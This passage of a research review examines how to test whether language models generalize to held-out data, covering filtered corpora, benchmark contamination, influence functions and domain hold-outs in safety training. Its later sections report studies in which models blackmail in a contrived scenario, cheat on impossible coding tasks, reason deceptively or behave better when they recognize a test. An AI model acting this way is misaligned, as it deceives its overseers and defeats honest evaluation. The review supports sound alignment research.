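| Those phrases, and plural measures treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | large drop |
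| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | large drop |
| Random text without these patterns | | 571,874 | little |

The first row is the most surprising, because removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" made almost no difference even though they look more like the missing construction than anything else on the list. "A few plums" and "6 months is a long time" look less like the missing construction but, like it, treat several things as a single unit. The first-row result is hard to explain if the models relied on surface similarity alone.

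The fourth row shows that they relied on it to some extent. In the corpus, adjectives are 14.6 times as likely as numerals to follow "a" or "an". This could lead a model to prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" even if it had learned nothing about plurals as units. A simple model that only counts sequences of up to four words was sensitive to the same change. The 47% therefore probably reflects both grammatical generalization and word statistics.

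All of these removals had much less effect when the 2,448 original phrases stayed in training. Models trained on the half of the direct examples with more varied adjectives and nouns generally gave new phrases higher scores than models trained on the more repetitive half.

### Testing poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments

Linguists have argued for decades about how much children can learn from indirect evidence. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which Noam Chomsky made famous, children must have some innate knowledge of language, because they reliably settle on the right grammatical rules despite hearing too little to rule out all the wrong ones. Researchers can test one step of this argument by training a model on filtered text and checking whether a learner without such knowledge can still find the right rule from the evidence that remains.

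In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested four standard examples of the argument together. They trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range that covers estimates of what children hear by age five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech and subtitles. They filtered out direct evidence for two of the examples.

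One test case was how yes/no questions are formed, as in "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" The direct evidence here is questions whose subject contains a relative clause, because they contradict the rule of moving the first auxiliary. These made up 0.22% of the sentences. The other test case was the choice of reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself". For this, the filter deleted every sentence with at least two nouns or pronouns before the reflexive, which removed 0.067% of the total.

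Yang and colleagues identified no direct evidence to remove for the remaining two examples, islands and the contraction "wanna". Islands are phrases that a question word cannot move out of, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical. "Wanna" works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

For the control arm, direct examples were put back at their natural rate. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on the two filtered examples, where guessing would score 50%.

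| Words of training text | Questions, filtered | Questions, control | Reflexives, filtered | Reflexives, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 65.1% | 62.1% |

Every filtered score is significantly above chance, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can generalize from indirect evidence alone. For questions, this is true only in a very weak sense. Filtering out the direct evidence made no difference because the models learned very little either way. With 100 million words of unfiltered text, they scored 51.9%, which is no better than guessing.

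The reflexives are better evidence, because accuracy rose with more text and the filtered models did about as well as the controls. But the filtered models seem to have learned only part of the rule. With 50 million words, they scored 79.9% when they had to ignore a noun outside the clause, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", but 50.3% when they also had to ignore a possessor, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

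Children seem to learn faster. In one study that Yang and colleagues cite, accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% in children aged about four to 89.4% in six-year-olds. The models reached only 73.1% with 100 million words, although the tests were too different for an exact comparison. The experiment weakens the claim that these patterns can't be learned without innate grammar, but it doesn't show that the models learned the same rules as children.

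### When indirect evidence was not enough

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added material containing invented words to a corpus instead of filtering out real ones. Removing a real word completely would require removing every related form as well. An invented word occurs only where the experimenters put it, so they know exactly how many times the model was trained on it.

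They inserted sentences with invented words, each up to 100 times, into 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small transformer on the result. For one of their seven grammatical patterns, they tested whether the model preferred "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The inserted sentence could be the correct answer itself, a sentence with the same structure such as "wug is painting herself", or one with a different structure such as "wug judges her work".

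Seeing the correct answer generally helped. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped on only about half of the patterns. For example, "wug is painting herself" did not help. This is a real failure, because the sentence shows that "wug" goes with "herself".

Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, but some of them don't determine the right answer. In "wug judges her work", for example, the work could be another person's. In another test, the model was trained on sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" and then had to choose between "some trees wugged the car" and "some trees wugged". The more often it saw the training sentence, the worse it did. "Wug" had always come last, so the model had apparently learned that nothing follows it, a rule that fits the training sentences as well as the intended one does.

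The form of an invented word can also reveal the answer. Oba and colleagues mostly used artificial tags without endings. When they used English-looking words with a plural "-s", the model scored over 80% on three of the patterns before it had seen the words.

These failures are compatible with the successes of Patil and colleagues. In the filtered corpora, the model had learned most of the words well from other sentences and had only missed seeing them in a particular combination, while Oba's model had to learn what kind of word "wug" was from a single repeated sentence.

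Other failures involve constructions that linguists consider closely related. In "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", "These snacks, Mary bought today" and "These snacks are tough to buy here", the object has moved forward and left a gap after the verb. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, reasoned that a model with a single rule for such gaps should improve on all three after extra training on one. They gave an LSTM extra examples of the first type in one experiment and of the second type in another. They concluded that the model relied on superficial properties of each construction instead of a shared rule.

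Howitt and colleagues also describe work by Lan and others on sentences with two gaps, like "Which papers did she file without reading?" Language models did poorly on these until the researchers added direct examples to the training data. Whether models learn islands is disputed. Yang and colleagues found that their transformers did well on two of the three types, but they note that Chang and others, using stricter scoring, found in 2025 that models trained on similar amounts of text had not learned those two.

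### Images without drawings

A much larger experiment used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP is good at recognizing objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs, and many researchers had attributed this to generalization from one kind of image to another. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing drawings, paintings and other renditions from the training data.

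They labeled 19,000 images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier. They applied the classifier to about 200 million images from the web and kept the 57 million it most confidently identified as natural. For comparison, they trained CLIP on 57 million images chosen at random from the same 200 million. An estimated 8% to 14% of the images in this random sample were renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
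|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on them by more than half but did not reduce its accuracy on natural images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained without renditions stayed at about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained with them as the training set grew from 4 million images to 57 million, so more photographs did not close the gap.

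An earlier study reached a different conclusion because it removed less. It deleted only the training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or around 11 million, were renditions. Deleting near-copies of test items can therefore leave many other examples of the same class in the training data.

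CLIP's drop looks far larger than the 5 points that the language models lost, but the scales differ because guessing gets half of all minimal pairs right. The training gaps also differ, because a corpus without "A sketch of lights" as a subject still contains all the phrase's parts, while a collection of photographs contains few pencil lines or flat areas of color. Many drawings may therefore lie outside what Marcus calls the training space, so the CLIP experiment is a weaker test of whether the model had a rule for combining familiar parts.

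### Choosing a strict or a loose filter

A strict filter deletes every sentence that might contain the construction, including many that don't. A loose filter deletes only the clear cases and leaves more examples of the construction in the corpus. Patil and colleagues chose strict filters to make sure the models never saw the construction, as did Yang and colleagues.

A strict filter also removes indirect evidence and other useful text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a setting at which their classifier accepted 28% of the web images as natural, compared with 61% at its default setting. They discarded more than half of the likely photographs to keep out nearly all of the drawings. Filtering can also change the remaining text in ways that help the model. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting complicated questions made their corpus simpler overall, which may have made question formation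 easier to learn.

Even a strict filter can miss cases. When Yang and colleagues read 1,000 of the remaining sentences with reflexives, they found six that were direct evidence. Misra and Mahowald's program had found 17 of 18 instances in a hand-checked sample, so they assumed, pessimistically, that it had missed 300 in the whole corpus. They then replaced 300 of the deleted phrases with scrambled ones to test whether that many could teach a model the scrambled order. This made almost no difference, so missed phrases probably don't explain the 47%.

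Leaks usually help a model, so a success is more convincing after a strict filter. If the model fails, the result is more convincing after a loose filter, because deleting too much usually hurts performance. Where possible, an experimenter should train on both versions, along with a control corpus that has the same amount of text removed at random.

### Why these experiments use small models

All of these claims depend on knowing everything the model read and being able to retrain it without some of it. This is practical for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 of them for a study that uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a model's behavior. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, and they say they could not afford to do the same with larger models.

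Leaks are also harder to control in a larger corpus. If "a beautiful five days" and similar phrases were as common in a corpus of ten trillion words as in BabyLM, the corpus would contain about 245 million of them. A filter that missed 1% would leave almost 2.5 million in training, a thousand times as many as BabyLM contained before filtering.

For most large models, outside researchers can't see the training data. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, scored above 90% on all nine parts of the test by Yang and colleagues, and Llama-2-7B scored 83% on Misra and Mahowald's phrases. Both scores are higher than any of the small models achieved, but they don't show whether either model generalized, because the training data may have included many direct examples.

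When a small model generalizes from filtered text, it proves that such learning is possible, but when it fails, a larger model might still succeed. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that changes in training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways, which gives some reason to expect the results to carry over to larger models. They also cite work suggesting that larger models draw on training text that shares fewer words with the test, so a large model might use indirect evidence that a small one cannot.

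## Checking that the class is gone and finding what replaces it

After removing a class, an experimenter has to check that the filter worked. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model will admit mistakes that cost somebody money, and has deleted every training conversation labeled as involving such a mistake. Direct evidence could still reach the model in four ways.

| Route | Example | Check |
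|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A double-booked hall and a lost deposit, described in words the filter doesn't look for | Search by meaning, then judge the closest matches |
| Mixed example | A long session filed under "code" in which the model admits that its bug charged customers twice | Label passages instead of whole documents, and read a sample |
| Earlier training stage | Similar admissions in the pretraining or midtraining text | Test the model as it was before post-training, or start from an earlier stage |
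| Text by another AI model | Recipes written by a model that had been trained to admit costly mistakes | Have a different model write the answers |

The recipes are technically indirect evidence because they don't belong to the held-out class, but they may reflect direct evidence that only the other model saw.

### Paraphrases

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by matching strings, such as 13 words in a row. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording differs. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training text.

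Researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest matches in each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each match duplicated the question. Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the programming problems from the website CodeForces. No standard string-matching or code-matching method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

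The judge was necessary because many close matches were merely about the same topic. Checking only the closest match would have missed most of the affected problems, since that match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems. The judge missed up to 30% of the looser matches in a hand-checked sample, so the true rates are probably higher.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect of such leaks. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, about the same as on the duplicated half. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates made little difference.

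They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For any given MBPP question, about 4 in 10,000 examples in the Olmo data were duplicates. When they added duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles at that rate, all three models they tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the puzzles without duplicates than they did after clean training. This may overstate the usual effect, because duplicating that many puzzles at once made 5% of the training examples MuSR puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also came from a decline in accuracy after clean training.

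These gains are a problem for held-out tests because paraphrases of a few cases can raise the score on the whole class. Deleting near-copies of the test items isn't enough, as the earlier work on CLIP and drawings also found. The search should start from many varied descriptions of the class, including some the experimenter doesn't plan to use in the test.

### Mixed examples

A document can be mostly about something else and still contain a few sentences of direct evidence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that models that learn efficiently may learn from a few mislabeled examples. Its method labels tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler features.

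With labels this fine, a filter could cut one passage from a coding session and keep the rest. When the disposition being tested is admitting mistakes, the filter has to cut both the mistake and the admission, because cutting only the admission would turn the session into an example of keeping quiet about a mistake.

Reading a random sample of the remaining data gives a rough limit on how much was missed. If 0.3% of the remaining examples were leaks, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is compatible with 300 leaks in a dataset of 100,000. Reading the categories where mixed examples are likely, such as long coding sessions, is a more efficient way to find leaks.

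### Words a pretrained model has already met

The COGS benchmark tests "hedgehog" as an object after showing it only as a subject, and relies on the assumption that the model has seen the word nowhere else. This holds for a network trained from scratch, but Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) pointed out in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that it is almost certainly false for T5, a Google model pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text.

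They compare the problem to a 1958 experiment in which children had to give the plural of "wug", the name of an invented creature. A child who says "wugs" must have a rule for plurals. If the experimenter had asked about slugs, the child could have remembered "slugs".

Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the COGS test words in two ways. In one version they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after searching T5's pretraining text to confirm that none appeared in it. In the other they added new entries to the model's vocabulary, whose embeddings had not been trained during pretraining. T5's accuracy on the full set of gaps fell from 83% to 64–69% with invented strings and to 6–32% with new entries. They concluded that earlier results had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

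An extra test makes this conclusion less certain. It used the replaced words in the same role as in training, so it measured how hard the words themselves were. The table compares its results with the lexical gaps.

| Test words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New vocabulary entries | 38–79% | 7–37% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the familiar one, so the lower score seems to come from the strange words, not the missing combination. With new entries, the new role was much harder. But a small T5 with no pretraining scored 75% on the full set of gaps under the same conditions, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%. Pretraining apparently made it harder for the model to use entries added later, which is a different problem from a leak.

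*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the comparison and found that replacing the words hurt pretrained models but not others. Every word is equally new to a model without pretraining, so this difference is inconclusive. COGS did have a leak, but these experiments don't show how much it raised the scores. Similar leaks affect image models. Peng, Uselis and colleagues found in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* that CLIP's accuracy fell as more of the tested combinations were missing from its training data.

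Invented words are still the best protection where they are possible, provided the experimenter also tests them in a familiar role. They help less with dispositions, because even if an experimenter invents a currency, the pretraining text will still contain many examples of people admitting to costly mistakes.

### Behaviors that survive filtering

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors from a model by filtering its post-training data. The behaviors included refusing harmful requests, using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid.

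The researchers fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples from its post-training data. They scored every example for how much it seemed to contribute to each behavior, using several methods, including asking another language model and computing influence functions. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, fine-tuned again and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random.

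For every behavior except refusal, the targeted deletions were generally no better than the random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for it didn't make the model say it less. Removing bold formatting from the training answers didn't reduce the share of the model's answers that contained bold, although a commenter who attempted a quick replication reported some success.

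The scoring methods themselves could work. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model misbehave on unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. When the language-model judge chose 6,000 examples to delete, its choices included 97% of the risky ones, and the misbehavior disappeared.

So the behaviors must have had another source. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, all of the behaviors except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. They suggest that midtraining had already taught the model to act as various kinds of assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning on answers would bring out one of them, along with its habits. Olmo's midtraining data contains an earlier collection of assistant conversations that its developers reused for post-training.

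Commenters raised the same point as an objection to the post's title. If midtraining contains much the same data as post-training, filtering only the post-training data leaves direct evidence in the midtraining data. Rosser and Lee had repeated the filtering for two behaviors on a version of Olmo 3 without midtraining. It worked somewhat better, especially for "your feelings are valid", but still less well than they expected. The midtraining data probably explains part of the failure. The rest could come from pretraining or from small contributions spread over thousands of examples.

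A simple check is to test the starting model before fine-tuning it. This can mislead, because a model that hasn't learned to act as an assistant may stop doing the task and not show a behavior it already has. The midtrained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, so Rosser and Lee began its reasoning with "Okay,", which helps it stay in the assistant role. This brought it closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviors, but not on refusal, the one behavior that filtering could remove.

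The earlier training stage that matters may differ between companies. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with fine-tuning on example answers, rather than to later reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that this may not be true of other models or later versions of Gemini.

### Text written by other AI models

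Much post-training data now consists of answers written by another model, the teacher. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment on what such answers pass on to the model trained on them. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash without post-training and fine-tuned it on the same 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data, varying which teacher wrote the answers.

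The traits measured included doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly did not when models from other companies had written them. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 led at least one of the two teachers to mention a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the model's confusion about dates, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with another teacher's removed the confusion.

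Dropping the prompts creates a held-out class, and the trait came back after training on the remaining 9,266 answers. Replacing the answers instead adds direct evidence against the trait, so its success doesn't show that the other answers were free of the trait. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining answers contained milder versions of the confusion or the model had inferred it from their general character.

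The most informative check for a held-out test would use two teachers that behave alike in the training situations but differently in the held-out class. For example, both might admit mistakes in recipes, while only one admits mistakes that cost money. If the student's handling of mistakes that cost money depends on which teacher wrote the recipes, it learned something from the text besides the visible examples.

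### Influence functions

Once an experimenter has dealt with the leaks, the next question is which of the remaining examples the model generalized from. Retraining without each example in turn would answer it, but is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here θ̂ stands for the model's trained parameters, θ̂₋ᵢ for the parameters it would have had without example i, and N for the number of examples. The function f measures the behavior of interest, and q is its gradient, the rate at which f changes with each parameter. gᵢ is the gradient of the error on example i. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves in each direction.

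At the end of training, the examples' pulls on the parameters balance. Removing one example leaves a net pull of gᵢ/N. Multiplying this by H⁻¹ gives the distance the parameters move before the pulls balance again, and multiplying that by q gives the change in behavior.

The formula's prediction can be close to the true change. Suppose a model's only parameter is its estimate of the average of 100 numbers, and its error on each number is half the squared difference, so H = 1. The average is 3 and one of the numbers is 102. For that number, g = 3 − 102 = −99, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the estimate by −99/100 = −0.99. The true change is −1, because the other 99 numbers have an average of 2.

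The formula assumes that the error surface is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Dai and colleagues explain that a network's scores are better understood as measuring how strongly the trained model responds to giving an example more weight. The Hessian is also too large to compute, so researchers use approximations. For the 67-million-parameter model that Dai and colleagues used, it would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. The scores also cover only one example at a time. If two sentences carry the same information, removing one might change nothing even though removing both might change a great deal.

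The function f also has to change smoothly, which accuracy doesn't. For each minimal pair, Dai and colleagues used

f = −log σ(m)

where m is the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This gives most weight to pairs on which the model's preference is weak or wrong.

They then tested the influence scores by retraining. For each of the 15 grammatical patterns that Patil and colleagues had filtered, they ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside those that the pattern's filter would catch. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model. The control was a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

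Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and in all five sets of models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing one pattern's influential sentences lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences' effect was mostly specific to that pattern.

Many of the influential sentences shared part of the target's structure. A model has to ignore the nearby "couch" when choosing between "themselves" and "itself" after "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", shows the same agreement without the distracting clause. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test did less damage, which is evidence against interpolation based on shared words.

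However, the direct evidence stayed in training in all of these runs. The experiment therefore shows that the sentences help a model learn the pattern, but not that a model could learn it from them alone. Dai and colleagues also didn't read a sample of the sentences to check for examples the filters had missed, so some of the effect could come from leaks. The losses were largest for patterns the models had barely learned in the first place.

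### Where influence scores mislead

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a three-step procedure to test whether influence scores point to the right examples in cases where the experimenter already knew which examples were right.

1. Isolate the property by separating the training examples that contain it from the rest.
2. Verify that the model learned the property from those examples, by training one model with them and another without them.
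3. Recover the examples, by checking whether the first model's influence scores rank them near the top.

The researchers trained models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Training at the larger scale is valuable in itself because it extends filtered-corpus training to much more text. With 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" from the training data lowered accuracy on such sentences from 86% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the largest corpus did not supply enough indirect evidence to replace the removed sentences. This result comes from one run and 100 test pairs, and the researchers chose the pattern because it seemed to depend on specific examples.

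The third step gave mixed results. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple search for shared words found examples with reflexives every time. Most of the other influential sentences were related in some way. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself".

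The scores were least reliable for facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, one would expect the most influential sentences to mention both places. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% did, and 66% mentioned only one. The most influential sentences also included many very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled each example's gradient to the same size, which gives a single name much more weight in a short sentence than in a long one.

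Influence scores also did poorly in Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice. The 6,000 examples that scored highest included 71% of the risky ones, but removing them only lowered misbehavior from 18.7% to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% when 6,000 examples were removed at random. Influence scores are therefore best used to suggest which examples to remove, and retraining without those examples can then test whether they caused the behavior.

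### What a second removal adds

Researchers first remove the held-out class from the training data. If the model still handles that class correctly, they also remove the examples it seems to have generalized from. The full design has four models.

| | Related examples kept | Related examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Held-out class kept** | Ordinary model | What Dai and colleagues tested |
| **Held-out class removed** | Standard held-out test | Second removal |

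Each removal needs a control that removes the same amount of data at random. If removing the related examples lowers performance far more when the held-out class is also missing, the model was using them as a substitute for direct evidence. Misra and Mahowald found this pattern with phrases like "a beautiful five days". If also removing the related examples has no effect, the model's success must have another source, such as a leak, an earlier training stage or evidence spread too widely for the experimenter to identify.

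Preparing the second removal is also a good way to find leaks. In the ranking by Dai and colleagues, direct evidence was more common among the most influential sentences than in the whole corpus. So an experimenter who ranks the filtered data by influence and reads the top few hundred examples is more likely to find leaks than one who reads a random sample.

If accuracy falls after the second removal, the examples that caused the fall can help show whether the model learned a rule or interpolated. The fall alone can't, because a model needs examples to do either. Suppose a model trained to admit only harmless mistakes also admits costly ones. If this depends mainly on a few training conversations about shopping and budgets, the model was probably relying on their resemblance to the held-out class. A rule is more likely if removing those conversations lowers accuracy no more than removing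 others with the same variety of mistakes. The second removal, like the first, should leave enough data to determine the right answer.

### Facts that no rule can restore

A model that performs well on the held-out class may have generalized, or examples of the class may have leaked into its training data. Arbitrary facts can help tell which happened. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a person's birthday in training cannot work it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts such facts with systematic ones like sums, which a model can work out from a rule.

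An experimenter can use this difference by adding invented people with random birthdays to the documents of the class to be removed, putting some in paraphrases and mixed documents, where leaks are most likely. After filtering and training, the experimenter asks the model for the birthdays. With 1,000 birthdays, guessing would get about three right, and would get nine or more right only about once in 500 tests. If the model handles the held-out class well but can't produce the birthdays, a leak through the filter is a less likely explanation for its success.

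The filtered model's failure to recall the invented people's birthdays is evidence that the filter worked only if a model trained without the filter learns them. Even then, the control can miss small leaks, because a few examples may be enough to bring out a disposition but not to teach a date. It also can't test whether the class appeared in earlier training stages, because the invented people were never in that data.

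Real facts are a poor substitute. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one half, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on the other. The filter may have missed some ways of naming people and places, and a model can often guess a real fact from related ones. Removing facts even helped with some questions. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw could become more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

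## Holding out whole domains in safety training

Developers produce much of their safety training data on purpose, so an experimenter can hold out a domain, such as medicine, by never adding safety examples from it.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran such tests at OpenAI for *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They defined 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, caution about serious risks, and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). A language model generated conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, each with grading criteria. In one health conversation, the user is writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria for this conversation, a good answer clearly retracts the claim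 and doesn't invent another citation.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with these conversations. The control run started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture.

| Conversations in the 5% | What training rewarded | Tested on | Result compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
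| All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | 53 evaluations | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those with all domains |
| All 12 domains | Generic helpfulness | 10 evaluations | None significantly better |

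When training included all 12 domains, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. This arm tests new tasks and formats but holds out no domain. One of the domains, AI systems and alignment research, is close to the subject of many of the evaluations.

The health-only arm is a much stronger test. Its average gain outside health was 11.3 points. The largest gain that Jagadeesh and colleagues give a figure for was on impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On a general test of misalignment, the increase from 0.840 to 0.877 was not significant. One evaluation got significantly worse, but they don't name it, so a reader can't tell what kind of situation the training failed to reach.

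### Which part of the training caused the gains

Adding the conversations changed both the situations in training and the behavior that training rewarded. To separate these effects, the generic-helpfulness arm kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of the 10 evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved 7 of them, so the improvement depended on the reward and not just on the conversations.

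That control used conversations from all 12 domains, however, so it doesn't quite match the health-only arm. The matching control would use only the health conversations and reward generic helpfulness. It would be worth running because some of the health-only gain could come from the health material itself. In a blog post about the experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models with a lot of health data do especially well on alignment and safety evaluations.

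Another possible explanation is that the trained model refused more often. With all 12 domains in training, it refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the control. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the two models only on requests that neither refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

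The average gain was 0.20 on the seven of those 20 evaluations that measure the trained traits directly, and 0.06 on the other 13. With refusals excluded, the gain for not cheating on impossible coding tasks remained, with scores of 0.145 for the control and 0.364 for the trained model, but the gains on deceptive reasoning and scheming disappeared almost completely. Refusing is sometimes the right answer, so this comparison leaves out some real improvement. The published check covers only the model trained on all 12 domains, so refusals could still explain part of the health-only model's gain on deceptive reasoning.

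Even the coding result is less certain than it looks. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the model trained on all 12 domains misbehaved 49.7% of the time, similar to the control's 47.3%. The error bars also account only for the choice of test samples, not for variation between training runs.

A model might also behave better only because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognize. The model trained on all 12 domains did better than the control on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53.

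The researchers also tried to steer that model into bad behavior. They began health conversations with an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser, which cut the control's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 but the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful adviser helped both about equally. The trained model also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

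### How far the health-only model had to generalize

A conversation about turmeric and a coding task have little in common on the surface. If a model generalized only to situations with a similar topic or format, learning to retract medical claims should not stop it from cheating on code. The result is therefore good evidence against the simplest kind of interpolation.

Both situations require the model to avoid presenting something false as true. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main hypothesis is that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few such tendencies. The held-out class combines a familiar trait with a new domain, much like a green circle after green diamonds and purple circles. Holding it out is an appropriate way to test whether the model learned a rule, but it doesn't show that a model would acquire a trait that no training example called for.

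The comparison with the green circle is limited because partial exposure requires the missing combination to be completely absent from training. The standard mixture, which makes up 95% of the training in every arm, may include examples that reward honest work on code. Such examples can't by themselves explain the difference from the control, which also trained on the mixture, but they may have made the transfer much easier.

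The same problem affects the arm without health and science. According to the blog post, OpenAI includes health data in several stages of training, so the starting model already knew a lot about answering medical questions. Rewarding the traits in law and engineering then improved its medical answers. This result is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model worked out from law and engineering how to behave in medicine. The model may already have known how to answer this way, and training may have made it do so more often, for example by strengthening a persona, or character, that it had learned in pretraining.

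A third question is how much of the benefit of full coverage a model gets without the held-out domain. On impossible coding tasks, the gain was 26 points with health conversations alone and about 22 points with all 12 domains. The second figure covers only requests that neither model refused, but few models refused these tasks. Leaving out 11 of the 12 domains apparently did not reduce the gain on this evaluation. The average gains of 11.3 and 9.1 points don't show that this holds more generally, because they come from different sets of evaluations.

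### Measuring the share of the gain that transfers

A smaller experiment allows a more exact calculation. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral-7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, only to be helpful. The resulting model complied with 92.1% of a test set of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. This was a much cleaner starting point than OpenAI's because the model showed almost none of the behavior that the researchers wanted to teach.

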